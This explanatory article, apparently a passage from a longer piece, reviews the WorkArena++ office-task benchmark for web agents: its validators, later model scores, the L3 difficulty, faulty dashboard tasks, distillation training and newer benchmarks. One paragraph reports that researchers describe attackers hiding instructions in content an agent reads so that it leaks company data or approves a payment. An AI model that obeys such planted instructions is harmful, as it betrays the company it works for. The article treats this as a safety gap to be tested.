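The validators may have rejected some successful runs. Lù and colleagues had six experts on web agents review runs on a selection of L2 tasks. The experts judged that a later version of GPT-4o had completed 18.4% of them, while the official validators accepted only 4.6%. Automatic checks can reject correct work over trivial differences. In an example from WebArena, the checker accepted only the name of a national park and rejected a full sentence that contained it. The researchers give no such example for WorkArena++, and people reviewing a long run might overlook a wrong value that a database query would catch. Even by the experts' count, GPT-4o failed more than four in five of the tasks.

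## What did the authors conclude, and how have later models done?

Boisvert and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 could not yet do routine office work on their own and that human volunteers still did better than the models. They treated this as a problem to solve, and suggested in their introduction that assistants able to take over tedious computer work "might be within reach".

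They also expected agents to fail in similar ways on other office software, but they did not test this, because every WorkArena++ task takes place on ServiceNow.

### What the authors left untested

No WorkArena++ task requires an agent to move between programs, for example to copy figures from an email into an accounting system. Boisvert and colleagues left such work to desktop benchmarks like OSWorld. They estimated that covering all kinds of office work and office workers would take thousands more tasks. They also wished they had tested models that accept very long prompts, such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its million-token limit.

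Safety is a more serious omission. A validator checks whether the agent produced the required result, so a high score is no evidence that the agent would ignore a malicious instruction planted in a ticket. Boisvert and colleagues called the lack of such evidence "an important barrier" to using agents in real workplaces. They proposed new ServiceNow tasks to test safety and cybersecurity, along with a hidden test set for competitions. A hidden set would help because models may have been trained on the existing tasks and their solution scripts, which are public.

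The authors had not built the safety tests by December 2024, when all nine published the BrowserGym paper with eleven others and again listed safety evaluation as future work. They also described how an attacker could hide instructions in content that an agent reads, tricking it into leaking company information or approving a payment.

The WorkArena++ paper names several possible harms from agents that succeed. People could lose jobs, companies that rely on agents could expose private data, and workers could gradually lose skills and become worse at making decisions. Running the models also uses a lot of energy. As benefits, the authors name higher productivity and better access to computer work for people with disabilities. They soon sounded more certain about job losses. WorkArena++ says advanced agents "may lead to job displacement", but the BrowserGym paper calls substantial and rapid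 displacement likely.

### Scores since the original paper

BrowserGym's developers reran the test in late 2024 with six newer models and nearly the same agent program. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 92 of the 235 L2 tasks, or 39.1%, about ten times the best score in the original paper. The developers suggested that it might have scored so much higher because Anthropic had trained it to operate computers.

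A newer version of GPT-4o scored higher, at 8.5%. The developers suggested that OpenAI's further training may have improved the model's reasoning, or that its training data may have included parts of the public benchmark. Their results do not show which explanation is correct.

At L3, Claude completed one task out of 235. To save money, the developers did not run the other five models at that level and assumed they would score zero, as the original agents had. Claude averaged 25 steps at L3 and 34 at L2, even though the L3 versions require more work. It probably ended many L3 runs early, which fits the original finding that agents misunderstood their assignment at the start.

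The highest scores so far are from runs dated August 2025, which the Hugging Face user jaiswala submitted to ServiceNow's public leaderboard in *new-results*. The agent program was again much the same, so most of the improvement since 2024 seems to come from the models.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. A dash means that the source reports no run at that level.

| Model | Reported or run | L1 | L2 | L3 |
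|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (newer version) | Dec 2024 | 45.5 | 8.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dec 2024 | 43.3 | 7.2 | – |
| o1-mini | Dec 2024 | 56.7 | 14.9 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Dec 2024 | 56.4 | 39.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | Aug 2025 | 40.6 | 3.4 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 50.9 | 11.5 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Aug 2025 | 63.3 | 40.4 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | Aug 2025 | 60.6 | 47.7 | – |
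| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 79.1 (30 steps) | 69.4 | 11.5 (100 steps) |

GPT-5 completed 163 of the 235 L2 tasks (69%) within the usual limit of 50 steps. The volunteers had completed 93.9% of a smaller sample at each level, so the gap between the best agent and people on L2 shrank from 90 percentage points to about 25 in about a year. On L1 and L3, jaiswala doubled the step limit and marked the runs as departures from the standard protocol.

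Skill at single operations explains only part of the progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini had almost identical L1 scores, but Claude completed 39.1% of L2 tasks and o1-mini only 14.9%. If failures on workflows came only from small, independent errors at each step, the two models should have done about equally well. Claude was probably better at something that matters more in longer tasks, such as recovering from mistakes or keeping track of its progress. It could also have been better at the particular operations that L2 workflows use most, which an average L1 score would not reveal.

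### Why is L3 still so hard?

GPT-5 completed 69.4% of L2 tasks but only 11.5% of L3 tasks, even with twice as many steps. L3 adds two operations, finding the procedure and closing the ticket. For these alone to explain the drop, GPT-5 would have to succeed at each only about 41% of the time, roughly half its average success rate on L1.

GPT-5 may still have had trouble working out what to do from a ticket and a help article, or it may have forgotten rules from the article once it moved to another page. Either would support Boisvert and colleagues' view that L3 tests understanding and memory as well as the ability to operate a website.

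GPT-5 may also have failed some runs because it closed the ticket without pressing "Update", a mistake several volunteers made until the organisers warned them. A run with this mistake scores zero even if everything else is correct. The leaderboard entry doesn't break down GPT-5's 208 failed runs, so it doesn't show how many failed this way. A researcher could find out by checking whether everything except the ticket was correct in each failed run.

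No one appears to have published an L3 score since GPT-5's, or any WorkArena++ results for the strongest models of late 2026. The 11.5% shows only how one model did in August 2025, and current models may do far better.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the missing dashboard scores

The most recent L2 results are from Lù and Reddy's *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7% on L1 and 41.6% on L2, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.4% and 40.0%. If an L2 task were four independent steps, each as hard as an L1 task, Gemini 3 Pro would be expected to score 40.3% on L2, close to its actual score. The same calculation gives 39% for GPT-5, which scored 69.4% on L2.

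The gap between Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5's scores doesn't show that Gemini was much worse at office work, because the two were tested on different mixes of tasks. Lù and Reddy tested Gemini on 185 of the 341 L2 workflows, whereas GPT-5's score is for the 235 instances of the agent curriculum. About a third of the 341 workflows involve reading a chart, and the curriculum is designed to give less weight to the group that contains most of them.

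Every model that Lù and Reddy tested scored zero on the 57 tasks they classify as dashboard tasks. That result is hard to believe for Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 82.5% of the chart-reading tasks on L1, along with all 90 catalogue orders and all 30 navigation tasks. In 2024, even GPT-4o completed two L2 tasks that required reading a chart.

A fault in the test accounts for at least some of the zeros. Lù and Reddy found four L2 tasks that every model failed because an item was missing from the ServiceNow catalogue. Their example is a dashboard task in which the agent must order a loaner laptop. They counted all four as failures. Four broken tasks cannot account for all 57 failures, but the same fault or a similar one may have affected other tasks. If all the dashboard tasks were broken, Gemini 3 Pro completed about 60% of the remaining 128.

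Their other category scores also need caution. Weighted by the number of tasks in each category, Gemini 3 Pro's scores average 39.4%, not the reported 41.6%. The model completed 81% of the L2 tasks labelled "filter", but only 35% of L1 filtering tasks, which should be easier. The step limits may partly explain the gap, since Lù and Reddy allowed 15 steps at L1 and 50 at L2. The overall score is safer than the breakdown, though it may be too low.

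### Can training on other websites help?

Lù and Reddy mainly wanted to teach a small model to use websites by having it imitate a large one. Boisvert and colleagues had proposed fine-tuning agents on recordings of their own ServiceNow scripts. Lù and Reddy used no ServiceNow data, so their experiment tests whether skills learned on other websites carry over to office software.

They generated the training data in four steps:

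1. A language model invented 250 people with different jobs and interests, such as a data scientist who builds robots.
2. Gemini 3 Pro explored six practice websites in the role of each person and wrote 3,000 tasks, with hints about how to recognise success. The sites included a forum, a shop and a map.
3. Gemini 3 Pro attempted the tasks without the hints.
4. Gemini 3 Pro then graded the attempts with the hints and kept the 2,322 that it judged successful.

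Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to reproduce the larger model's written reasoning and action at each of 16,353 steps. Its score rose from 33.3% to 51.5% on L1 and from 2.2% to 9.7% on L2, where it completed 18 tasks, up from four.

In one L2 task, the agent had to find the date a hardware warranty expired. The untrained model took 35 actions, kept returning to the home page and never reached the list of hardware. The trained model searched for the right part of the site, filtered the list by user and reported the correct date after 19 actions.

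These results give some support to the claim that office tools and other websites pose similar problems, but the gains were uneven. Success on L1 orders rose from 57.8% to 96.7%, while success on L1 list filters stayed at 1.7%, or one task in 60. At L2, the trained model recognised none of the 26 infeasible tasks. Size mattered more than this training for long workflows. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters completed 18.9% of L2 tasks without the training, nearly twice as many as the trained 9B model.

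One of Lù and Reddy's checks raises a doubt about the original training proposal. When they removed the written reasoning from the training data, the 9B model's score on WebArena fell from 41.5% to 33.6%. Boisvert and colleagues' recordings contain pages and correct commands but no reasoning, because a script produces them. A model may therefore learn less from them than from a stronger model's successful runs. None of the work described here tests this directly, and recordings from ServiceNow would have the advantage of showing the model the software it is tested on.

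### How do agents do on newer tests?

Newer benchmarks provide some evidence about 2026 models. *WebArena-Pro*, published in November 2026, tests web agents in areas such as communication, analytics and travel. As in WorkArena++, an agent gets credit only for a fully completed task, and it has at most 50 steps.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place at 62.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, their developers' own coding agents. A coding agent is a harness (the program around the model) designed mainly for software development. Kimi 3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 60.3% in another coding agent, OpenCode.

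Scores were much lower with GenericAgent, the harness behind all the later WorkArena++ scores in the table above. The best score with it was 30.3%, for Gemma 4 31B and for Gemini 3.1 Pro with added functions for watching video and listening to audio. Two Qwen models scored 5.0% and 15.7%. The 32-point gap between the best results with each harness makes it plausible that a different harness would raise scores on WorkArena++ too, but the models also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the harness alone. Testing this would require running the same model on the same tasks with both harnesses.

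A score of 62.3% on *WebArena-Pro* can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 69.4% on L2, because the two benchmarks use different websites and tasks. The 50-step limit is the same for both, but it may not be equally restrictive, since GenericAgent allows one browser action per step on WorkArena++ and a coding agent may be able to do more.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026) is closer to WorkArena++ in subject. It introduces Thinkingbox, a test of business workflows in which an agent's actions change stored records. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of the tasks on a single try, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32.1%. On HumanEval+, a test of writing short programs, the two models were almost level at 95.2% and 94.2%. The researchers could not verify the settings used for the Claude models and noted that Opus 4.6 gave unusually repetitive answers, so the size of the improvement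 on Thinkingbox is uncertain.

The researchers also repeated each task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 91.1% of the tasks at least once, but only 30.6% every time. It could do most of the tasks but not reliably, which matters for a company that wants to hand over a job completely.

The WorkArena++ scores don't show how consistently an agent completes the same task, because they come from one run of each task instance. GPT-5, which scored 69.4%, might always complete about seven in ten tasks and never complete the others. Or it might have a 69.4% chance of completing any task, in which case it would complete a given task 20 times in a row less than 0.1% of the time. A company could safely automate many tasks in the first case and almost none in the second.
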